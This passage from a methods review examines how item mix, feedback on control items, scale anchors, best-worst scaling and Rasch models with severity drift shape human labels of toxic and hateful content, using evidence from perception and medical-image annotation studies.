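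Selecting contentious items has a less predictable effect. In the image dataset DIVE, it left few clearly unsafe pairs, which should make borderline pairs look worse. But such selection also tends to remove clearly safe pairs, which should make borderline pairs look better. The net effect depends on how many of each were removed and how extreme the remaining ones were.

Randomizing the order separately for each annotator does not solve the problem, because all the annotators still see the same mix of items. Their labels may be consistent within the dataset but follow a different standard from labels in another dataset. Training a classifier on both datasets would then teach it that a comment's toxicity depends on which dataset it came from.

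The same problem could distort comparisons between AI models. Suppose annotators judge an old model's responses in one batch and a safer new model's responses in another. Because the new model produces fewer severe responses, annotators may judge its borderline responses more strictly. The labels would then understate the improvement, as in the worked example, where they showed only half of the difference between two batches. Levari and colleagues raise a similar concern that institutions trying to reduce social problems may fail to recognize their own success.

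A filter that automatically deletes threats and slurs leaves human moderators with a milder queue, and they may begin to remove comments they would previously have allowed. If the platform then retrains the filter on their decisions, the filter will delete more borderline comments, and the next queue will be milder still.

Suppose comments are spread evenly between severity 0 and 10, and moderators judge them only against the others in the queue. Because the spread is even, a comment's position in the range matches its rank, and the moderators remove everything above the midpoint, 5. If the new filter deletes all comments above 5, the next queue runs from 0 to 5, the moderators remove everything above 2.5, and the cutoff halves again each time the platform retrains the filter.

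Real moderators would follow this pattern less closely because they remember worse comments from earlier months, they have written rules, and users appeal some of their decisions. New moderators who have only seen the filtered queue lack those memories, so their standards are more likely to drift than those of experienced colleagues.

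## Feedback from control items and missed rare cases

The findings of Levari and colleagues suggest that annotators will start to call milder comments toxic if toxic comments become rare. But older research found that people who check luggage X-rays or medical scans miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In harm annotation, the low-prevalence effect would produce too few toxic labels, whereas the shift described by Levari and colleagues would produce too many.

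### Why feedback changes the direction

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the contradiction. The dot experiments had given participants no feedback, whereas experiments on missed targets often gave it after every answer. The team repeated the dot task with 60 online workers, who each did it once with feedback and once without. In each run, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but only 10% of the next 400 did.

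Without feedback, participants called more dots blue once blue dots became rare, as in the original experiments. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue, whatever the shade. The team found a similar reversal when 48 other people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, although in that task the category widened only among people who had not yet done a run with feedback. Both groups worked online, so these results make the failed online replication that Röseler reported somewhat less worrying.

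Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of both their answers and their errors. Suppose an annotator misses 20% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 comments are toxic, she makes ten errors of each kind and answers "toxic" 50 times. If only ten are toxic, she makes two misses and 18 false alarms, and answers "toxic" 26 times. With feedback, she learns that 18 of her 20 errors were false alarms, so she flags less. Without feedback, she notices only that she now says "toxic" about half as often, and she may think she has become too lenient.

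When blue dots were rare, participants who received feedback sometimes failed to call even the bluest ones blue. If the same happens with comments, annotators may miss some obvious threats as well as borderline insults.

Rarity can make people more reluctant to report a target even without feedback, at least when they have to look for it among other objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on this kind of search. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The shift was about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every answer than with none, which implies that it was still sizable without feedback. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so all these figures may be too high. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence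 induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 98 people searched for a letter without feedback. When targets were rare, they made more false alarms, but their misses did not clearly increase.

Reading a one-line insult is more like judging a single dot, whereas checking a long chat transcript for one dangerous sentence is more like a search. When checking a transcript, annotators may stop looking too soon whether or not they get feedback.

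### Novices, experts and the next batch

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested the same idea on a medical task. The study analyzed the judgments of 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, who had to spot blast cells. These are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. Each person judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after the first 120 images.

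The team used two standard measures to separate skill from willingness to say "blast":

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the share of blast cells that a person identifies, and $F$ is the share of normal cells that the person wrongly calls blasts. The function $z$ converts each share to a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling the two kinds of cell apart. The criterion $c$ is zero for someone who favors neither answer and positive for someone who is reluctant to say "blast".

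With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast when blasts were rare, though professionals changed less than novices. Professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year also shifted significantly. Without feedback, neither group clearly shifted. Among novices who started without feedback, the criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09, toward a wider category, but this could easily be chance. Experienced content moderators might therefore be less affected by feedback than new annotators, but they are probably not immune.

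The effect of feedback also lasted into the next run. Novices who had just finished the run with feedback began the other one with an average criterion of 0.89, although half the cells were blasts again. They stayed about as reluctant to call a cell a blast throughout the run, since they got no sign that the mix had changed. For someone with a $d'$ of 0.7, roughly the novices' level, raising the criterion from 0 to 0.89 increases misses from 36% to 71% and reduces false alarms from 36% to 11%.

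*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports this carry-over in a much larger group. On DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images, 803 people judged whether skin lesions were melanomas, in blocks of 80 images. When a block included feedback, people were more reluctant to report melanoma in the next block if 20% of the images had been melanomas, and more willing if 50% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. The carry-over was modest, but it showed no sign of fading, even when more than a day passed between blocks. Annotators trained with feedback on a half-toxic set may therefore label more items toxic the next day than annotators trained the same way on a mostly harmless set.

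Raising the penalty for misses may not be enough to prevent such effects. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The joint effect of feedback order and reward schemes*, report that even severe penalties for missing a target made little difference. The order of feedback again mattered. Participants who started without feedback were more willing to report a target than those who had it first and then lost it.

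### Changing the mix of control items

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the mix of control items changes how people label the other items. They ran contests on DiagnosUs in which 290 people looked for blast cells. One third of the images were control items, and annotators saw the correct answer after judging each one. They got no feedback on the other two thirds, where the share of blast cells was always 20%.

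The team randomly assigned the app's users to four versions of the contest. The versions differed in whether blast cells made up 20% or 50% of the control items, and in whether annotators gave a yes-or-no answer or used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast. Only the control items counted toward the prizes, but annotators could not tell which images these were until they had answered. The team knew the correct answers for the other images too, so it could count the errors.

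When 20% of the control items were blast cells, individual annotators missed about 35 to 40% of the blast cells in the other images and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the normal cells. When 50% were blast cells, annotators missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This happened with both kinds of answer.

Epping and colleagues plot the error rates for balanced control items without listing them, but a rough calculation shows how many false alarms balanced feedback can add. An annotator who misses 37% of blast cells and raises false alarms on 12% of normal cells has a $d'$ of about 1.5. If balanced feedback moves the annotator's criterion to zero and leaves $d'$ unchanged, both error rates become about 23%. The set without feedback had 150 images of blast cells and 600 of normal cells, so the annotator would find about 22 more blast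 cells and raise about 64 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if missing a blast cell is at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

Reluctance to label a cell a blast can be partly a sensible strategy. The contest rewarded accuracy, and if only one cell in five is a blast, an annotator makes the fewest errors by saying "no" in doubtful cases. Balanced control items changed both which answers were most likely to win and what annotators learned about the proportion of blasts.

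Blast cells also made up 30% of all the images annotators saw, compared with 20% in the other contests, because a third of the images were half blast cells and the rest were 20% blast cells. Some of the drop in misses may therefore have come from seeing more blast cells rather than from the feedback.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, give some reason to think so. Their participants searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The team added 50 displays that each contained a target, with one letter in 80% of them and the other in 20%. Participants then found the more frequently added letter in 78.9% of the ordinary displays that contained it, up from 70.5%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could be due to chance. The benefit did not clearly depend on whether participants got feedback on the added displays.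 In an earlier version of the experiment, where every added target was the same letter, participants got no better at finding the other one.

If this carries over to harm annotation, control items consisting only of slurs would help annotators notice slurs but not coded threats. It may not carry over, because eye tracking showed that participants looked first at letters resembling the more frequently added target, whereas an annotator reads all of a short comment. Range-frequency theory even predicts that adding severe comments without feedback will make borderline ones look milder.

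Telling annotators that they miss too much can have a similar effect to balanced feedback. Kunar and colleagues falsely told one group of 20 participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback but raised more false alarms, with no significant change in $d'$. In another experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error also increased false alarms but did not reduce misses. A supervisor's warning about missed threats may likewise lead annotators to flag more comments without making them better at recognizing threats.

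### When more votes make the label worse

Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students looked for blast cells without feedback but knew how common the blasts were. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Telling annotators that toxic comments are rare may therefore make them miss more, even without feedback. If annotators share a reluctance to label comments toxic, majority voting can make the problem worse.

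Suppose each student has the same chance $p$ of recognizing a blast cell and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three students are right or exactly two are. With $p = 0.489$, the chance is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.484$$

A majority vote of three students would therefore be right 48.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for one student. The loss is small but grows with the number of votes. A majority vote of seven would be right 47.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 41%. In the experiment, majority votes of seven missed more blast cells than individual students when blast prevalence was 10%, but did better than individuals at 25% or 50%.

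Majority voting can make hard cases even more likely to be missed, an effect that doesn't show up if we assume every cell is equally hard. Suppose students miss half of the blast cells 20% of the time and the other half 82.2% of the time, which also averages 51.1%. A majority of three misses about 10% of the easy cells and 92% of the hard ones. The average miss rate barely changes, but the chance of catching a hard case falls from about 18% to 8%. In harm annotation, the hard cases might be veiled threats. A team that keeps the individual votes can at least see that some annotators flagged them.

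Voting did help in the field experiment, where individuals missed fewer than half of the blast cells. With yes-or-no answers and 20% blasts among the control items, majority votes of nine annotators missed 28% of the blasts. If all cells were equally hard and errors were independent, individual miss rates of 35 to 40% would give a majority miss rate of 17 to 27%. The actual rate was probably higher because there were some cells that most annotators misjudged.

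Epping and colleagues then trained neural networks on the labels and tested them on other images. Networks trained on the yes-or-no majority labels missed 24% of blast cells, slightly fewer than the labels themselves had missed. Networks trained on labels from contests with balanced control items missed significantly fewer but had a slightly higher false alarm rate. Even a slight rise matters when normal cells outnumber blast cells four to one, because a one-point rise in the false alarm rate then adds four times as many errors as a one-point rise in the miss rate.

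### Recalibrating probabilities

If annotators give probabilities, a team can correct a shared reluctance after they have finished. Epping and colleagues did this with a straight line in log-odds. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the corrected probability $f(p)$ follows from

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The shift $\beta$ raises or lowers all the probabilities. A slope $\alpha$ above 1 pushes them toward the extremes, while one between 0 and 1 draws them together. The team estimates both from the control items, where it can compare the stated probabilities with the correct answers.

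A stated probability of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, whose logarithm is −0.62. A slope of 1 leaves this unchanged, and a shift of 1 raises it to 0.38, which corresponds to odds of 1.46 and a probability of 0.59. With a cutoff at 0.5, the label changes from "no" to "yes". A probability of 0.05 rises only to 0.13, so a cell that the annotator considered clearly normal keeps its label.

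The team tried this in two steps. It first recalibrated each annotator separately, then averaged nine of these probabilities for each image and recalibrated the average. The results below are for the contests with 20% blast cells among the control items:

| Label | Missed blast cells | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, original answer | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One annotator, recalibrated | about 58% | about 3% |
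| Nine annotators, yes-or-no majority | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine recalibrated annotators, averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals made them miss more blast cells, which is expected when only 20% of cells are blasts. At that prevalence, an image an annotator is unsure about is usually a normal cell, so a well-calibrated probability for it is below 0.5. For an annotator with a $d'$ of 1.5, the criterion that minimizes total errors would produce about 57% misses and 5% false alarms, close to what the team found. Recalibrated individuals were wrong less often overall, on about 14% of images compared with 15 to 20% before, and were worse only at finding blast cells.

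The average needed its own correction because several uncertain judgments can together provide strong evidence. If the base rate is 0.20 and two annotators independently give a cell a well-calibrated probability of 0.35, the combined probability should be about 0.54, but the average is still 0.35. In one example set, about 75% of the images with an average between 0.29 and 0.43 were blast cells. Recalibrating the average moved many of these images above 0.5.

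With a positive slope, this correction cannot change the order of the images. The group had therefore already ranked the cells well, and most of the misses came from cutting the ranking at 0.5. A team that needs only yes-or-no labels could get the same result by using the control items to choose a lower cutoff. In the example with a shift of 1, that cutoff would be 0.27. Recalibration is more useful if the team wants to train a model on the probabilities.

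Among networks trained on labels from these contests, those trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blast cells. But for every set of labels, the networks' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels themselves. A toxicity classifier trained this way would probably need recalibrating too.

Correcting individuals can be enough in other tasks. In a poster about distinguishing photographs of real people from AI-generated faces, Hegeman (2024) reports that recalibrating individuals worked where simple averaging failed. Half the faces used for recalibration were real, so there was no low base rate to pull a doubtful face's probability below 0.5.

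Recalibration needs a further adjustment if the share of positive items differs between the control items and the rest. A correction estimated on balanced control items gives odds for a set that is half positive. If only 20% of the other items are positive, those odds are four times too high. Subtracting $\ln 4$, about 1.39, from the log-odds fixes this, so a corrected probability of 0.5 becomes 0.2. This adjustment assumes that the positive control items are as hard to recognize as the other positive items, which is unlikely if the team chose only blatant threats as controls.

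### What annotators learn from toxicity control items

Epping and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may differ in content moderation. One important difference is where the correct answers come from. Whether a cell is a blast does not depend on the annotators' opinions, although the three specialists who labeled the 748 images in the study by Lyu and colleagues agreed on only 547. The answer to a toxicity control item usually comes from a written policy or the majority of an earlier panel, so annotators who get feedback on it learn that policy or majority view as well as how common toxic comments are.

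The dot experiment shows how strong this influence can be. Participants drew the line between blue and purple in different places without feedback, but feedback moved them toward the same line, which Lyu and colleagues had placed arbitrarily at the middle of the range. The participants agreed more, but they had not discovered where blue really begins. Their $d'$ hardly changed, so they had not become better at telling the shades apart.

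An annotator may consider "Go back to your kitchen" rude but not toxic. If the comment is a control item whose expected label is "toxic", she is told that her answer was wrong. She will probably flag the next sexist joke, whether she has changed her mind or just wants to keep her job. If everyone gets the same correction, agreement on such jokes will rise, and the team cannot tell from the labels alone how many annotators still disagree.

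Feedback that reduces differences between annotators is useful if the team wants to apply a platform's policy consistently, but harmful if the dataset should record how different people see the same content. Recalibration can also remove these differences. If members of a minority recognize a threat where the earlier panel saw a joke, recalibration lowers their higher probabilities as if they were errors. One alternative is to have annotators estimate what share of a defined population would find a comment toxic, and to check those estimates against a survey.

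Teams could also limit feedback to comments that nearly everyone agrees on. Annotators would then learn less about where to draw the line, but they would still learn how often the answer is "toxic", so the mix of toxic and non-toxic comments would still matter. A control item like the photo of an Irish dog in DIVE can show whether someone is paying attention. But if annotators got feedback only on harmless items, every correction would be for a false alarm, and they might become too reluctant to flag anything. Teams can check for drift by repeating ordinary items without giving any answer.

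An experiment could measure the two kinds of learning separately. Annotators would get feedback on a few borderline jokes and on clear control items, of which 20% would be toxic for one group and 50% for the other. The answer key would mark the jokes as toxic for half of each group and as harmless for the other half. Everyone would then label the same new comments without feedback. If annotators learn mainly how common toxic comments are, the mix of clear items should affect their labels for all kinds of borderline comments. If they learn mainly the view behind the answer key, the key should affect their labels more, especially for new jokes that resemble the ones they got feedback on. Researchers should also ask annotators for their own opinions at the end, separately from the labels, to check whether the feedback changed their opinions as well as their labels.

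## Scale anchors, comparisons and models of annotator severity

Recalibration depends on control items with known answers, which are hard to find when people disagree about what is toxic. A team can also try to build a severity scale that is less sensitive to context. It can ask for numeric ratings and be careful about what else the form displays, ask annotators to compare comments instead of rating them, or collect ordinary ratings and estimate how strict each annotator was.

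### A displayed value of 100

In an earlier study, crowdworkers agreed more about computer-written text when they rated it against a reference text with a set value of 100. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, suspected that the 100 itself might explain some of this agreement. They had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot replies to 50 Reddit conversations for readability and coherence (relevance to the conversation), using any number they liked. The form also showed 41 of the workers the original human reply with a value of 100. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen, and the rest rated them on separate screens.

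| Questions | Anchor | Average rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | None | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen | 100 | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens | None | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens | 100 | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The anchor moved average ratings toward 100 on both forms and increased agreement in three of the four comparisons. The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which are high when ratings differ a lot between items but little between people judging the same item.

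The rise in the averages depends heavily on a few slow workers. Among the 50 people who finished faster than average, the anchor raised ratings by only about two points on either form. Among slower workers, it raised them from 39.7 to 72.4 on one screen and from 58.8 to 83.0 on separate screens, but this group included only 11 people without an anchor and 16 with one. (The article gives two versions of the group sizes, and only this one reproduces the overall averages.) Workers with an anchor also took longer, so the slow workers in the two groups may have been different kinds of people. Santhanam and colleagues call their study exploratory, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

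### How bias can increase agreement

Suppose two annotators would rate an insult 20 and 60 out of 100. If the form also shows them another insult rated 80, and each moves a quarter of the way toward that rating, they give 35 and 65 instead. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30, so they seem to agree more, but their average rises from 40 to 50 even though the insult hasn't changed.

An intraclass correlation would not detect this kind of agreement. If the anchor pulls every rating a quarter of the way toward 80, it shrinks the differences between items and between annotators by the same proportion, so the correlation stays the same. The higher correlations in the chatbot experiment therefore need another explanation.

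The reference value may have had the harmless effect of giving workers a common unit, since on a scale without limits one person may think in tens and another in hundreds. Workers may instead have begun to judge how closely each reply resembled the human one. They would then agree more, but they would give a low score to a sensible reply that took the conversation in a different direction. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the number and the human reply always appeared together.

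Guidelines for harm annotation often pair a rating with an example. If they show a racist joke rated 4 out of 5, annotators learn roughly what a 4 means, but they may also start looking for racist jokes and overlook other kinds of abuse. A team could check for this by randomly assigning annotators to groups and giving each group a different example of a 4. If the groups then rank new comments differently, some of the agreement within each group comes from its example.

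### Sliders and written descriptions

The starting position of a slider could also act as an anchor. The chatbot experiment provides no evidence on this because workers typed their ratings, and the translation ratings that Mathur and colleagues analyzed provide none because every slider started at the midpoint. Nobody seems to have varied the starting position in a harm-labeling task, although this would be easy.

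If annotators move away from the starting position but stop too soon, a simple model of the rating is

$$r = (1-w)x + wS$$

where $x$ is the rating the annotator would otherwise give, $S$ is the starting position and $w$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose a team starts the slider at 20 for half the annotators and at 80 for the rest, and the second group's ratings are 6 points higher on average. Then $w$ is 6/60, or 0.1.

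Random starting positions alone do not remove the effect. If they average 50, a comment that deserves a 90 will still get an average of 86. But once the team knows $w$, it can correct the average: (86 − 5)/0.9 = 90. A simpler option is to hide the slider's handle until the annotator clicks on the scale.

Written descriptions of the scale points should help annotators use the numbers in the same way, but the evidence is thin. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three language models rate the risk in medical advice from 0 to 5, with descriptions of a 1, a 3 and a 5 for each of six categories. For instructions about treatment, "stop your insulin" was a 5 and advice to try a saline rinse was a 1. Even with these descriptions, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.19 and 0.31 in the two categories that required the most clinical judgment,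 compared with 0.53 to 0.71 in the other four. The study did not test a scale without descriptions, so it can't show whether they improved agreement, and human annotators may use them differently from models.

Some evidence suggests that human raters remain inconsistent even with examples. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were, from −4 to 4. The form gave example words for both ends of the scale and the middle. When workers rated 180 of the terms a second time, minutes to days later, they changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer gaps. Again, the study did not include a scale without examples for comparison, so the examples may have helped somewhat.

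### Choosing the most and least offensive comment

*You are an expert annotator* (2024), a study of automated labeling, points out that annotators may also change what they mean by a number after seeing more examples. Best-worst scaling avoids this because annotators don't assign numbers. They see a few items, usually four, and choose the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least.

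In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used best–worst scaling to score 6,000 Reddit comments for offensiveness. They formed 12,000 random groups of four, with each comment in eight groups, and had six people pick the most and least offensive comment in each group. A comment's score is the share of its 48 judgments that picked it as the most offensive minus the share that picked it as the least offensive.

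Suppose one group consists of a greeting, "You drive like a drunk goose", a cruder insult and a death threat. An annotator chooses the threat as the most offensive and the greeting as the least. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving open only whether the cruder insult is worse than the goose comment. After all 48 judgments of each comment, the totals might look like this:

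| Comment | Most offensive | Least offensive | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death threat | 45 | 0 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Cruder insult | 27 | 2 | 19 | 0.52 |
| Goose comment | 14 | 8 | 26 | 0.13 |
| Greeting | 0 | 38 | 10 | −0.79 |

An annotator who thinks all four comments are terrible can make the same choices as one who thinks they are all fairly mild. In the notation used for ratings, annotator $j$ sees comment $i$ as having severity $\theta_i + \alpha_j + c$. Comparing the comments cancels out both the annotator's severity, $\alpha_j$, and any context effect, $c$, that shifts all four equally.

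Hada and colleagues claim that their method greatly reduces desensitization, because someone who has read a lot of abuse may no longer find a comment very offensive but can still see that it is worse than another. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying what annotators had read before. The argument fails if comparison changes which features annotators notice, as it seemed to with the fraud and the robbery in Rachlinski and Jourden's experiment. Comments are grouped at random, so each appears with many different neighbors, which should average out much of this effect.

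### How reliable the comparisons are

To test reliability, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgments of each group in half, calculated scores from each half, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets. Part of this consistency may come from quality control, since they discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 70% of the researchers' answers on control items. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove people with a different idea of what is offensive.

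Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with their nine-point scale on the same 3,207 words and phrases. With equal numbers of answers, the correlation between scores from two halves of the answers was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for some difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

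Best-worst scaling also reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers as the rating scale, but this overstates the savings. For each answer, the annotator reads four terms and makes two choices. At three answers per term, annotators read each term 12 times on average, compared with ten times for ten ratings. This hardly matters for single words, but reading takes most of the time for long comments, so best-worst scaling may save little or no work there. It also exposes annotators to at least as much abuse as the rating scale does.

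### Scores that depend on the other comments

When annotators compare comments instead of rating them numerically, the resulting scores describe each comment only in relation to the rest of the dataset. Annotators must choose the most and least offensive comments in a group of four, even if all four are friendly greetings or all four are death threats.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if annotators all agree on the ranking. Let $q$ be the share of comments in a large dataset that are milder than the one in question. In a random group of four, the comment is the most offensive if the other three are all milder, which has a probability of $q^3$, and the least offensive with a probability of $(1-q)^3$. Its expected score is

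$$B = q^3 - (1-q)^3$$

A comment's best-worst score is 0.50 if it is worse than 80% of the dataset and −0.50 if it is worse than only 20%, a difference of half the scale. In the earlier range-frequency example, the same change in rank shifted a five-point rating by 1.2 points, or 30% of the scale. Best-worst scores can therefore depend more on the mix of comments than ordinary ratings do. Disagreement between annotators weakens this dependence, because a comment's distance from the others then matters as well as its rank.

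However, best-worst scaling makes this dependence the same for every comment. With ordinary ratings, a comment's score can be distorted because one annotator got a severe batch. In Ruddit, every score is relative to the same 6,000 comments, whichever groups an annotator saw. This also suggests that an old and a new AI model could be compared fairly by putting responses from both into the same groups.

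Comparing scores from different datasets is much harder. About a third of Ruddit's comments were deliberately chosen for very negative words, and another third for words associated with excitement or anger, so a mild insult would probably score higher in a random sample of Reddit comments than in Ruddit.

Moderators also cannot decide which comments to remove from best-worst scores alone. Hada and colleagues describe −1 as maximally supportive and 1 as maximally offensive, but a score of zero does not necessarily mean that a comment is neutral. If a team dropped all the supportive comments from the dataset and repeated the process, the neutral ones would move toward −1. To find a cutoff, the team could ask annotators whether they would remove each comment in a sample. Differences in annotators' strictness would then affect the cutoff, but not the order of the comments.

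### Linked batches in Measuring Hate Speech

The Measuring Hate Speech project kept ordinary ratings and tried to correct them statistically. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had about 10,000 American crowdworkers label 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Ten questions covered aspects of hate speech from disrespect and insults to calls for violence and genocide. The team used the answers to place each comment on a scale from support for a group, through neutrality, to calls for its extermination.

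The main difficulty in correcting for annotator severity is that high ratings can come from a harsh annotator or from hateful comments. If Ana and Ben rate entirely different comments, nobody can tell which explanation is right. If they rate some of the same comments, their ratings of those comments show who is harsher. They can also be compared without any comments in common, as long as each shares some with Carla.

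Kennedy and colleagues built these links into the batches. Each worker got 20 ordinary comments and six from a reference set spanning different levels of hatefulness. The ordinary comments came in groups of four, and each group went to four workers. Between 500 and 1,200 people rated each reference comment. As a result, the ratings formed one connected network in which no two points were more than six steps apart.

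The design also made annotators' batches more alike, because the groups and reference comments covered a wide range of hatefulness and no worker saw only benign or only hateful comments. This should reduce differences between annotators that come from the mix of comments in their batches. The mix was still not typical, since the team included a far higher proportion of hateful comments than the 1% or less it estimated for online comments in general.

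The form may also have introduced bias because annotators who said that a comment did not mention an identity group skipped most of the questions. A similar filter may have encouraged people to choose quick answers in the 2022 tweet experiment. Linking the batches does not correct for this kind of bias.

### The Rasch model

A Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, places comments, questions and annotators on the same scale. For comment $i$, question $q$ and annotator $j$, the version that Kennedy and colleagues used can be written as

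$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_i - \delta_q - s_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing answer $k$ over the next milder answer. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta_q$ is how hateful a comment has to be before people agree with the question, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$. The annotator's term, $s_j$, is how much more hateful a comment has to be before that annotator chooses the harsher answer, so a higher value means *fewer* hateful labels.

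The estimated difficulty was −0.94 for the question about insults, 0.86 for the direct question about hate speech and 3.11 for the one about genocide. Take a comment with a score of 1.36, and suppose for simplicity that each question has only a yes and a no answer, with $\tau_k = 0$. For an average annotator, the log-odds of calling it hate speech are 1.36 − 0.86 = 0.5, a probability of 62%. Other annotators and questions give these probabilities of a "yes":

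| Annotator's bar | Insult | Hate speech | Genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (low) | 96% | 82% | 32% |
| 0 (average) | 91% | 62% | 15% |
| 1 (high) | 79% | 38% | 6% |

The correction reverses this calculation. Suppose 38% of a group of annotators with a bar of 1 call comment A hate speech, and 38% of a group with a bar of −1 say the same about comment B. The raw rates are equal, but the model gives A a score of 1.36 and B a score of −0.64 because A's annotators had a higher bar.

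Kennedy and colleagues reject agreement between annotators as the main test of quality because they think annotators who differ in severity should give different answers. Their model instead requires each annotator to be consistent. They report a reliability of 0.94 for both the comments and the annotators' severity, so the model could distinguish strict annotators from lenient ones well.

They go further and say that the resulting scale does not depend on the particular comments or annotators in the study. This holds only if the model is right, and context effects could make it wrong. The model estimates an annotator's bar by comparing that annotator with others. If a severe mix of comments raises everyone's bar by 0.5, the comparisons stay the same, and every comment scores 0.5 lower than it would in a milder mix.

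### When the bar moves during a batch

The Rasch model also assumes that each annotator's severity stays constant throughout the session. The regression in *Who and What?*, which covers four datasets of harmful language including this one, makes the same assumption by giving each annotator a constant intercept.

Suppose an annotator's bar rises steadily from −0.5 at the start of a batch to 0.5 at the end. The probability that they label a comment hateful, when an average annotator would do so half the time, falls from 62% to 38%. The model estimates a bar of about 0 and predicts 50% throughout. If every annotator drifts this way and sees the comments in the same order, the model scores the first comments about 0.5 too high and the last about 0.5 too low.

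Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, proposes a model for essay grading in which the bar can change over time:

$$s_{j,t} \sim N(s_{j,t-1}, \sigma_j)$$

Here $t$ is a period such as an hour or a day, and the bar in each period is a random step away from the bar in the previous one. The typical step size, $\sigma_j$, is near zero for a steady grader and large for one who drifts. Linking the periods this way lets the model estimate the bar at any time from an annotator's earlier and later ratings. For harm labels, a team could divide a batch of 50 comments into five periods of ten.

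In simulations with two graders per essay, linking the periods instead of estimating each one separately reduced the typical error in estimated grader severity from 0.40 to 0.28. The error in the essay scores hardly changed (0.57 to 0.55). Uto generated the data from the proposed model, so gains on real data may be smaller. This kind of model therefore looks more useful for finding annotators whose severity drifts than for improving the labels.

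Changes in an annotator's bar would still be hard to detect within one batch. Even if the comments' scores are already known, ten yes-or-no answers to borderline comments give an estimate of the bar with a standard error of about 0.63, so a rise of 1 over the batch would be barely distinguishable from noise. Averaging over 100 annotators reduces the standard error to about 0.06, so a team could detect a drift that most of them share, provided it varied the order of the comments.

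### A bar that depends on the previous item

An annotator's bar may also jump from one item to the next. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add a term for this, which in simplified form is

$$s_{j,t} = s_j + \rho_j\,\theta_{\text{previous}} + e_{j,t}$$

where $e_{j,t}$ is random variation. They call $\rho_j$ an anchoring effect, but a positive value means contrast, because a severe item raises the bar for the next one. A negative value means assimilation. If $\rho_j$ is 0.2, an annotator who would normally call a borderline comment hateful half the time does so 35% of the time after a threat with a score of 3, and 65% of the time after a friendly comment with a score of −3. Each annotator has a separate $\rho_j$, so the model can represent a group in which half contrast, half assimilate and the average shows nothing.

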